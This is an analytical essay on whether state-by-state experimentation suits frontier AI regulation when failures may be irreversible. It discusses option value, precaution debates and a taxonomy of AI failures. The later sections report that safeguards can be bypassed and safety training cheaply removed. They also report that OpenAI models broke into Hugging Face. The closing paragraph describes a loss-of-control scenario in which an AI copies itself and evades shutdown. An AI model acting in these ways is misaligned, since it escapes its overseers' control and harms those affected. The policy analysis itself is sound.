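# Regulatory Experimentation Across Jurisdictions When AI Failures May Be Irreversible

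## What is the laboratories-of-democracy argument, and what does it assume?

The laboratories-of-democracy argument is that governments should be allowed to try different policies on the same problem, because everyone can learn from the variety while only the place that tries a policy bears its risk. Americans usually make the argument about their fifty states, but it applies to any set of jurisdictions, meaning states, countries or blocs that can make and enforce their own rules.

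Rules for the most capable artificial intelligence systems now vary by jurisdiction. California, New York and Illinois have approved laws, the European Union has its own, and Britain and China have taken other approaches. Some of the failures these rules aim to prevent could cross borders, and some might be irreversible. The argument for varied rules developed around problems that stay within borders and can be undone.

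### The ice case

The image of the laboratory comes from a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925 Oklahoma declared the making and selling of ice a public business. New entrants needed a licence from the state's Corporation Commission and had to prove at a hearing that the town needed more ice. The commission could refuse if the town's licensed plants could meet the demand. The New State Ice Company held a licence and had invested $500,000 in its Oklahoma City business. When Liebmann bought land in the city and began building a rival plant without applying for a licence, the company sued to stop him.

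It lost at every level. Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that ice was an ordinary trade, like a grocer's or a shoemaker's, and that the law tended to create monopolies. He held that the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution protected Liebmann's freedom to enter such a trade, and that Oklahoma could not avoid that protection by calling the law experimental. Sutherland allowed that states might experiment, but said they could not dispense with "certain essentials of liberty" to do so.

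Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, joined by Justice Harlan Stone. Much of the dissent argues that a legislature could reasonably limit entry into businesses like ice, where plants are expensive and two half-used ones may cost customers more than one busy one. The best-known passage concerns the Depression. Brandeis described an economy with more factories than it could use, and reported a proposal to require something like the Oklahoma licence before anyone put new capital into an overbuilt industry. He did not endorse the proposal, writing "Whether that view is sound nobody knows", and he thought the remedy might prove worse than the problem. But he argued that science and invention had advanced by trial and error, and that judges who denied governments the same method were taking on a grave responsibility. He added that the federal system fortunately allows a single state to "serve as a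 laboratory", if its citizens choose, and try new things "without risk to the rest of the country".

Brandeis gave no argument for his claim that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country." He hardly needed one for ice, because if Oklahoma had misjudged, Oklahomans would have paid too much for it. Sutherland did not dispute the claim, since his objection concerned the rights of a man inside the state. The case that gave the argument its laboratory image therefore never tested whether an experiment's effects stay within the state that tries it.

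Other states were already copying Oklahoma's law. Arkansas passed a similar one in 1929, and its supreme court struck down the power to refuse new companies but upheld the price controls. Legislators in five more states had introduced bills. The dissent has stayed influential longer than the Supreme Court's decision. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, the Court never overruled the decision, but later rulings gave legislatures such broad authority that they effectively replaced it.

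### The steps, and what they need

Brandeis gave the idea a sentence. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Different jurisdictions adopt different rules for the same problem.
2. The rules have different results, and people can see them.
3. Other governments compare those results with their own.
4. The rules that worked spread.
5. Governments drop the rules that failed, and nobody else adopts them.

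Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* describes state AI laws as a natural experiment of this kind. It adds that fifty states can test rules at the same time, so the country learns sooner than it would if one national government tried one rule after another.

The laboratories argument is often combined with a different defence of local rules, that people in different places want different things and should be able to have them. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* makes both arguments, calling for state experiments with rules that fit local needs. Differences in preference can justify varied rules even if governments never learn from one another, but the laboratories argument depends on governments learning something without suffering more harm than they can bear.

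The laboratories-of-democracy argument assumes five conditions: the rules really vary, their effects stay local, people can observe the outcomes, governments can correct their errors, and governments are able and willing to learn from one another.

Real variation is less common than the number of statutes suggests. Rubenstein doubts that American states act as independent laboratories, because national interest groups and model bills spread the same ideas from state to state. Rubenstein adds that the states come to resemble "a single lab with multiple locations" if companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere.

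Keeping a rule's effects local matters for two reasons. It makes the experiment fair to people outside the jurisdiction, which was Brandeis's concern. It also makes the results easier to interpret, because a neighbour without the rule serves as the comparison, and that comparison is of little use if the rule affects the neighbour too. The same idea underlies a principle from economics, reported in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), that each issue belongs with the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its policies.

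Observing a rule's outcome requires showing that the rule caused it, and the two sides in the ice case disagreed about whether it had. The company's lawyers told the Court that conditions in the trade had noticeably improved since 1925, mostly because of the law. Liebmann's lawyers replied that the plants had bought better machinery, which they could and should have done without any law. Settling the dispute would have required a comparison with a similar state that had not regulated its ice trade.

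A legislature can repeal almost any law, but repeal corrects an error only if it more or less restores the earlier conditions without too much loss. Repealing Oklahoma's law probably would have done so. Brandeis pointed out that a commission could end a licensed monopoly whenever the public interest required it, and a rival could then have built a plant.

The argument also assumes that governments learn from each other's results. A government may lack the staff to judge a neighbour's results, or may understand them but ignore them because of partisanship or lobbying. It may also prefer to wait while others make the effort to experiment first.

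How much governments learn from policy trials depends on variation, observation and their willingness to learn. The harm from those trials depends on whether losses stay local and can be corrected. The argument for variety is merely weak if governments learn little, but following it can be dangerous if losses spread or cannot be repaired, because it means running more trials when any one of them might hurt everybody.

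### Seat belts, stairs and cigarettes

Seat belts are a case where the conditions roughly held. The US government has required belts in new cars since 1968, but each state decides whether people must wear them. New York passed the first such law in 1984, when a Washington Post poll found that 65% of Americans opposed mandatory belt laws. Other states then acted at different times. A state's law mainly affected people on its own roads. Officials already counted road deaths, which were common enough for a change to show up. Legislatures could repeal a law if they disliked the results, and they could copy a neighbour's law without special expertise if they liked its results.

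A state that was late to pass a seat-belt law could correct its error only in a narrow sense, because the new law could not bring back people who had already died unbelted. But each state's losses were limited and built up slowly enough for others to notice, and a new law could prevent most further losses. An irreversible failure, as the term is used here, is a harm that nobody can undo within the time that matters without unacceptable sacrifice. Every road death is irreversible for the victim, but a late seat-belt law was not an irreversible failure for Ohio or Texas as a whole.

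Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) for Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a far-reaching AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked for advice on what to do instead. The report treats seat belts as evidence that a safety rule need not spoil a technology, and cites a federal estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. It uses building codes to make a similar point. A step in a Californian staircase may be at most 7.5 inches high and must be at least 10 inches deep. Regulators reached standards like these through a good deal of trial and error, and the standards have not stopped builders from building houses.

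Tobacco regulation shows how state experiments can go wrong. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research, but they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single mild line on the packet, while a bill in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones. The weaker federal regulation then overrode the states' stronger efforts. This case is awkward for the laboratories argument because the experiments went badly even though the effects of smoking rules stay mostly within borders, apart from some smuggling. They failed because companies obscured the outcomes and the federal government cut short the variation among states.

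### What is different about AI

Bommasani and colleagues do not think these precedents carry over neatly to AI. They argue that governments can draw a boundary around seat belts, building codes, pesticides and, largely, tobacco, but that computing crosses boundaries, as climate change and biological threats do. Society also has a fraction of the time it had with seat belts, which the country argued about for decades after Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. A person can become much safer by buckling up or quitting smoking, whatever the neighbours do, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society once companies have deployed it widely. Even the Oklahoman facing an ice monopoly could opt out, Sutherland observed, by buying an appliance for a moderate sum and making ice in his kitchen.

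The closer precedent, in their view, is the internet. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It copied itself from machine to machine and within a day had compromised 5–10% of all internet-connected computers, while Morris tried and failed to shut it off. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that powerful AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms", though they add that experts disagree about how likely these are. They still want California to set an example, and they see the states as a lively place for new policy. In effect, they accept the laboratories argument's claim about learning but give reasons to doubt its claim that the learning will do little harm.

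The laws in dispute concern frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models of their time, and the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model in any country.

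To separate frontier models from the rest, legislators usually start with a FLOP threshold, which is based on the total number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model, not the speed of the computation. The EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds a $500 million test of the developer's annual revenue, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains.

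The American dispute is also about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. A ceiling stops states from experimenting with stricter rules, but it may also be the result of a successful experiment. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then asked for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules. In 1967 Congress agreed to override the states' rules and allowed only California to seek a waiver. California's experiment had influenced the national government as well as other states.

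Both sides of the debate over frontier AI now invoke Brandeis's image. CSIS concludes that the states are serving as laboratories by trying out several kinds of law. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that "these are laboratories of democracy", as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The White House, by contrast, has asked Congress for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", in a framework quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Adam Thierer, in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, rejects the image outright because, in his view, one or two large states end up setting the rule for the whole nation.

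Fiefia and Thierer disagree about nearly everything here, but both are concerned about effects that cross state lines. Thierer worries that a strict state's rules affect everyone else. Fiefia would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states but make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the ones Brandeis's condition excludes. Federal responsibility only partly solves the problem, because the United States is itself one jurisdiction among several, and a failure that can spread from Utah to Nevada can probably spread to France. Whether the argument still holds between countries depends on which of its five conditions are met when the rules being tried are for frontier models.

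## When does trial and error pay, and when does a possible irreversible loss overturn it?

Trial and error works when a government can drop its bad policies before their harm exceeds the benefits of its good ones. An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on being able to stop in time.

Suppose a state must choose between a light rule and a strict rule for a new technology. If the technology is safe, the light rule is better by 10 units a year, because people get more use out of the technology. If it is unsafe, the light rule is worse by 30 units a year. The two cases are equally likely, the state learns which is true after one year under the light rule, and it gives equal weight to each of the next ten years.

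If the state can reverse the light rule, it should try it. Half the time, the state gains 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The other half, it loses 30 in the first year and goes back to the strict rule. The average of +100 and −30 is +35. The first year alone has an average loss of 10, but it shows the state which rule to use for the next nine years.

Now suppose that nothing can stop the loss once it has begun. The state still learns after a year whether the technology is safe, but if it is unsafe, the state loses 300 anyway. The average of +100 and −300 is −100, even though the odds and the yearly amounts have not changed.

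If another state's trial reveals the answer, the state can keep the strict rule for a year and switch only on good news. Half the time it then gains 10 a year for nine years, so waiting is worth +45, provided that a failed trial hurts only the state that ran it. That is more than the 35 from a reversible trial of its own. This is a problem for the laboratories argument, because each state does best by waiting for another to run the trial, and if they all wait, no trial takes place. If only its own trial can reveal the answer, and nothing can stop the loss, the state should never try the light rule and so ends up with 0.

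### Option value

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves room to act on later knowledge. Two papers set out the idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should go ahead with an irreversible development, such as building on wild land, if it will know more about the consequences later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

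The simplest version has two periods. A government can develop the land now or leave it alone. If it leaves it alone, it can decide again in the second period, when it will know what development is worth. Call the net gain from having the land developed b₁ in the first period and b₂ in the second. The second gain may turn out to be negative, and today the government knows only how likely each value is. Writing E for the average over those possibilities, developing now is worth b₁ + E[b₂]. Waiting is worth E[max(b₂, 0)], because the government will develop later only if b₂ turns out to be positive. It should therefore wait if

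E[max(b₂, 0)] > b₁ + E[b₂].

A planner who ignores the information to come would make the later choice now, based on the expected value of b₂, and so value waiting at max(E[b₂], 0). This is never higher than the true value of waiting and is usually lower. Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

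The argument applies even to a risk-neutral chooser, who would take any gamble with a positive average outcome, because both sides of the inequality are plain averages. Henry proved that even risk-neutral planners take irreversible steps too often if they replace uncertain amounts with their averages. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached a similar condition for business investment. A company should commit itself only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

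The even odds in the example hide this effect, because an irreversible light rule was a bad bet anyway. It shows up if the technology is 80% likely to be safe:

| Choice | Even odds | 80% likely to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Try the light rule now; the state can reverse it | +35 | +74 |
| Try the light rule now; nothing can stop the loss | −100 | +20 |
| Wait a year for the result of another state's trial | +45 | +72 |
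| Never try the light rule | 0 | 0 |

If the technology is 80% likely to be safe, going ahead with the irreversible rule is worth +20, and a planner who looked only at averages would do it. But waiting is worth +72, because the state gives up an average gain of 2 in the first year and avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 270 over the other nine, which is worth 54. If no new information were coming, the state should go ahead whenever the technology was more than 75% likely to be safe. If the state will learn in a year whether the technology is safe, that threshold rises to about 97%.

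Real rules vary in strictness, which makes the result less clear-cut. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions change when a developer can build on part of the land instead of all or none of it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for holding back holds in more situations than economists had recognised. But it can fail if people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later, because they may find even a year's delay too great a sacrifice.

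### Where the knowledge comes from

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information arrives with time, whatever the government decides. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". For example, botanists can survey a forest whether or not anyone plans to build a road through it. But some knowledge comes only from acting, so a government that waits won't gain it.

This can reverse the advice. For the technology that is 80% likely to be safe, with a loss that nothing can stop, waiting is worth 72 if the answer will come from elsewhere, so the state should wait. If the state can find out only by trying, waiting is worth nothing and going ahead is worth 20, so it should go ahead. People who agree on the odds and the stakes can therefore still disagree about whether to hold back, because they disagree about what they would learn by waiting.

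When states serve as Brandeis's laboratories, a state can learn from a neighbour's trial by waiting, without running one itself. The states taken together can learn only by acting, since one of them has to run the trial. The option-value argument is therefore a good reason for each careful state to wait, but not a reason to think that the country as a whole can learn safely.

### The dispute over trial and error

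Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought modern societies had become far too reluctant to try things. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience. He described anticipation, in a passage quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, as "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience means learning from error how to recover in better shape. He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better.

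Wildavsky's main reason was that forbidding a risk also harms people. Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, recounts his argument that a ban on a slightly toxic chemical with a long record may push people towards a substitute about which much less is known. Most improvements in medicine and product design have come from trial and error, so a law that requires today's safest practice can prevent a safer one from emerging. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, adds his point that wealth protects people, because richer people eat better, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. He concluded that a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills.

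These are good arguments about pesticides and medicines, where harm usually arrives gradually. They have less force where a single mistake could be fatal, as Wildavsky recognized. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from. But they were describing a society that had lost confidence in its institutions or saw its surroundings as precarious, which is not the same as a society in real danger. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky argued in his letter *Trial Without Error* (1979) that risk was unlikely to have risen so fast in so many areas at once. He thought people's fear had more to do with themselves than with the world.

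Three Mile Island was in some ways the kind of error he had in mind. People within fifty miles received an average radiation dose of less than 1% of what they receive naturally in a year, according to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988). The accident exposed poor management and design faults, and regulators changed the rules on operator training, control panels and emergency procedures. But the accident might have been much worse if engineers had not anticipated that people would make mistakes and built the reactor with wide margins and backup systems.

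Morone and Woodhouse, whom Wildavsky encouraged when their project was in difficulty, asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They expected to find that regulators had done badly, but found much of the regulation sensible. Trial and error, they argue, needs errors that are bearably mild and feedback that is clear and fairly prompt. Pesticides came closer to meeting these conditions than they had expected. Beekeepers noticed dying bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, entomologists confirmed the cause by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting, and orchardists learned not to spray until the blossom was over. DDT was a harder case because persuasive evidence of its harm took about 25 years to build up.

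Where a technology does not meet those conditions, Morone and Woodhouse would create them artificially, by protecting against the worst outcome first and experimenting afterwards. Their best example is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, which raised fears of new epidemics in the mid-1970s. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required the rest to take place under physical and biological containment, so that an escaped organism would be unlikely to survive. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios, concentrating on the strain of bacteria that most laboratories used. As the results were reassuring, the institutes gradually relaxed the rules, eventually dropping all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

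In the worked example, this means shrinking the trial. Suppose that the odds are even and a loss can't be stopped once it starts, but the state can try the light rule on a tenth of the technology's users. If the technology is safe, the state gains 1 in the first year and 90 over the other nine. If it is unsafe, the state loses 3 a year for ten years, or 30. The average is +30.5, compared with −100 for the full-scale trial. This result assumes that a small trial can show whether a large one would be safe, and that the harm stays in proportion to the size of the trial. The second assumption would fail if one escaped organism could start an epidemic, or if danger began suddenly at some unknown point.

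Genetic engineering was also the easiest of the five cases, as Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge, because scientists could contain the risk and test it. Nobody can contain damage to the ozone layer. Once American reactors grew too large for engineers to guarantee that the containment building would hold, regulators had to rely on preventing accidents. Morone and Woodhouse also concede that part of the good record was luck and that some harm may not have appeared yet. They looked only at the United States, which leaves out the 1984 leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, that killed several thousand people.

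One proposed remedy for slow feedback is to run trials in parallel, which resembles the laboratories argument. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project did not have time to test one way of enriching uranium before trying the next, so it pursued several at once. Parallel trials save time, as Rubenstein argues for the fifty states, but they do not make an error less severe.

Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that trial and error does not work for existential risks, which he defines as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine. With such risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Governments would need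 to identify a threat before it had done any harm and accept the cost of acting against it.

His claim does not apply to every disaster. He classifies Bhopal, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and both world wars as disasters from which humanity could recover and learn. He also accepts that milder versions of a danger can be informative. The impacts of small meteors, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a species-destroying one, though he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. His argument still allows experiments like those on recombinant DNA, which taught researchers about a catastrophe without causing one. An essay published by the IEET, a transhumanist institute, objects that he treats risk as a threat and never as an opportunity. It adds that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than everyone. Survivors could learn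 from such a disaster, but no responsible government would approve it as an experiment.

Wildavsky and Bostrom differ mainly over how likely the worst case is, and the result of the calculation depends heavily on that probability. If the light rule still gains 100 over ten years when the technology is safe, but an unsafe technology would cause a loss of a million instead of 300, a risk of about one in ten thousand is enough to cancel the gain. Experience is a poor guide to risks that small, so an uneventful first year under a light rule, which was decisive in the worked example, would be almost no help here. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal which implied that a typical reactor should have no more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of an accident that killed somebody nearby. Morone and Woodhouse point out that a hundred reactors would have to run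 for hundreds of years to show that they met it.

Wildavsky is probably right about most technologies, whose failures are limited and frequent enough to learn from. For a technology that might be an exception, the recombinant DNA approach is the best available, as long as somebody can build the containment. If nobody can, the choice is between forbidding the technology and accepting a risk whose probability is largely guesswork. In that case, the possible size of the loss ought to weigh heavily.

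### When the restriction cannot be undone

A strict rule does not always keep options open. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like the harm it is meant to prevent, can be irreversible, for instance when a company has bought equipment that has only one use. A restriction can do lasting damage in at least three ways. People who would have benefited from the technology may die before the government loosens the restriction. The agency that enforces the
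restriction and the companies protected by it from competition may fight to keep it after the reasons for it have gone. Engineers and investment may also move abroad and not come back.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. He adds a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes the option as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

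A premium differs from a ban because it has a limit. In the example with an 80% chance of safety, waiting was worth 52 more than going ahead, so the state's premium for the chance to wait should be at most 52. The principle also needs a narrow definition of irreversibility. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. Neither a year without a useful technology nor a year spent cleaning up after a harmful one can be recovered. He suggests that the word can refer either to lost flexibility or to the loss of something unique.

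A strict rule can leave the state with as little flexibility as going ahead does. In the 80% case, suppose that the strict rule, once passed, will never be lifted. The state then cannot act on good news, so the rule is worth 0, and going ahead for +20 is the better choice even though nothing could stop the loss. If the state might lift the rule, waiting is better only if the state is at least 28% likely to do so when the good news comes. Critics of regulation are therefore right that the case for a pause depends on the pause ending. At even odds, the strict rule is better even if it is permanent, because going ahead brings an average loss of 100.

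The possible losses on each side are harder to treat as equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post from a group that favours regulation, complains that opponents of precaution talk as if every choice had equal risks on both sides. It argues that if the alternative to offshore oil drilling is using less energy, drilling risks irreversible harm and using less energy risks hardly anything. That is too simple as a general rule, because going without usually harms somebody. But a strict rule can forfeit no more than the benefits the technology would have provided, while the loss from an existential failure has no such limit. The main exception is a technology that would itself prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom, for example, suggests that advanced nanotechnology in medicine might one day end the threat of biological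 weapons, though he also ranks the misuse of nanotechnology among the greatest dangers. Delaying it would therefore prolong one existential risk to reduce another.

A country that loses its technical lead to another may never regain it, but much of its loss is the other country's gain. For the world as a whole, the shift is an irreversible harm mainly if the new leader is less careful.

Governments have a mixed record of lifting restrictions. Regulators lifted the recombinant DNA rules within a few years because they had planned for testing and acted on the results. The Delaney Clause, which banned from American food any additive that caused cancer in animals, however weakly, remained law, but regulators rarely applied it and saccharin stayed on sale. Rules for nuclear power mostly grew stricter. Morone and Woodhouse report that when American regulators turned to preventing core melts in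 the mid-1960s, research into how a melting core behaves stopped, on the reasoning that there was no need to study an event that would not happen. Twenty years later, regulators still could not say how much radioactive material a melted core would release, so they could not tell whether their precautions were too strict or too weak. A government that adopts a strict rule in order to learn must also fund the research, or it may never find out whether it is safe to lift the rule.

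## Which AI failures cannot be undone?

The worked examples assumed that a state either can stop a loss or cannot. Real AI failures are harder to sort. A company can switch off a harmful chatbot in an afternoon, but the chatbot may already have helped a swindler empty somebody's bank account. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, but most of them may do nothing bad with it. Four questions help to separate the cases:

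1. Can anyone withdraw the cause?
2. Can anyone repair the damage?
3. How fast must people act, compared with how fast they can?
4. Will they still be able to respond after the failure?

A permanent act is not always an irreversible failure, because people may be able to repair or prevent its consequences. The fourth question matters most because a society that still has its experts, its institutions and its freedom to act can keep working on the damage, even if that takes decades.

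| Failure | Withdraw the cause? | Repair the damage? | Time to act | Able to respond afterwards? | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful model on the developer's own servers | Yes, once somebody notices | Usually | Hours to weeks | Yes | Plenty |
| Published weights | No | Depends on the use | Mostly before release | Yes, in most cases | Good on removing safeguards, thin on severe harm |
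| Stolen weights | Almost never | Depends on the use | Before the theft | Yes, in most cases | Little in public |
| Disclosed method of attack | No | Systems yes, exposed secrets no | Until others use it | Yes | Two cases in 2026 |
| Mass-casualty attack | Sometimes | Not for the dead | Days, if contagious | Usually | Indirect |
| AI running outside anyone's control | Uncertain | Uncertain | Possibly hours | In doubt | One incident that people stopped |
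| Extinction or lasting seizure of power | No | No | Only beforehand | No | None direct |
| Slow dependence | Yes, at a rising cost | Partly | Years, with no clear alarm | Less and less | Early findings about individuals |

### Models that a company can switch off

Many customers use frontier models through an API, which sends their requests to a model on the developer's machines. They never hold the weights, so the developer can alter the model, block a user or shut the service down. Governments can also use this control. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government issued an export directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

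Withdrawal works only after somebody notices the problem, and safeguards fail often enough for the delay to matter. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI has said it could have reacted sooner to prevent its own models from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

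Switching a model off does not undo what people have already done with it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well-documented uses of AI, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. A bank can refund money lost to fraud, but a victim of fake intimate images may never get them off the internet. In such cases the harm is irreversible for the victim, as a road death is, but not for society.

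### Published and stolen weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2025) says these open-weight models enable research and widen access to powerful tools, but notes that nobody can recall them after release. The developer's safeguards are also easy to remove, as experiments reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) show. One team undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, and another stripped out safety behaviour with about a hundred training examples. A third team did something similar to a closed model through its developer's paid retraining service, though a developer can shut down such a service.

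Those models are now old, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the safeguards on open models are relatively easy to remove, and researchers have yet to develop reliable ways to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous ability.

How much this matters depends partly on how good the open models are. The 2025 update put them less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so if a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, defenders have perhaps some months to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it too.

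Published models also go out of date. This helps in computer security, where a defender with this year's model has an advantage over an attacker with last year's. It helps much less in biology, because a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus could still do so just as well in ten years. Vaccines might have improved by then, but the human body would be no harder to infect.

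Theft of a frontier model is worse in some ways than publication by its developer. The thief gets the model at once, while defenders outside the company get nothing and may not know that they need to prepare. Police might recover the thief's disk but could hardly show that it held the only copy. But a thief who wants an advantage has a reason not to share the model, so fewer people may end up with it. Estimates of how often theft happens are mostly guesswork, because a company might not detect a theft and might not announce it if it did.

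### Attacks that nobody can unlearn

A method of attack is harder to withdraw than a file, because people can remember it or work it out again. The clearest recent example involves HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a method for checking who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000. A non-specialist researcher gave it occasional guidance. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. For a small test version, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size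 versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as large to be as secure as their designers intended.

The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said the straightforward repairs would make it uncompetitive. No users suffered, because nobody had deployed the scheme. Anthropic had also told the designers about the attack in June. Had Anthropic kept the attack secret, others would probably have found it soon. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a mathematician who had been working towards the same attack says only one modest step was missing, and the university adds that a human reached similar results later that week.

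Anthropic's account of HAWK raised the question of what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in a system that people rely on. By December this had happened, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They do not suggest that this will keep the flaws hidden for good, and note that "American labs are not the only research labs".

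The remedy is to replace the vulnerable cryptography with newer "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics. The two companies expect to finish switching in the first half of 2027, but others will take longer. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives target dates of 2029 for Google and 2030 for US federal agencies, whose deadline used to be 2035. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, one of them might help someone else rediscover the flaws before much of the world has switched. This is speculation, because the companies were testing unreleased models and have not disclosed how hard the flaws were to find. US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat".

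Some of the harm may be irreversible even if the switch to post-quantum encryption goes well. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). New encryption protects messages sent after people adopt it, but not the copies adversaries already hold. The agency also warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

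The replacements also carry some risk. Schneier, who was surprised by the agency's urgency, notes that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Otto reports that separate work by Anthropic found no practical attack but made the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of them over the long run. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), was more optimistic in July. He thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was choosing new ones anyway.

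### Mass death, loss of control and extinction

A mass-casualty attack is irreversible for the people it kills, but the society around them usually survives and can learn from it, which is why Bostrom counted Bhopal and the world wars as recoverable disasters. A contagious disease is more dangerous than a chemical leak because it keeps spreading while officials work out what has happened. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that lockdowns and border closures work far better early in a pandemic, when governments know least.

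The evidence that AI makes such attacks more likely is indirect, and no publicly known mass-casualty attack has depended on AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, though the tests did not demonstrate that they would. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of that name, says that 23% of the best-performing specialised AI tools for biology have high potential for misuse, and that more than half of those are fully open-source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

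The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Engineers could stop such a system by cutting the power if it ran only on their own machines. If it had copied itself elsewhere, it would be harder to remove, like the program Morris released in 1988, and unlike that program it might notice attempts to remove it and find ways around them.

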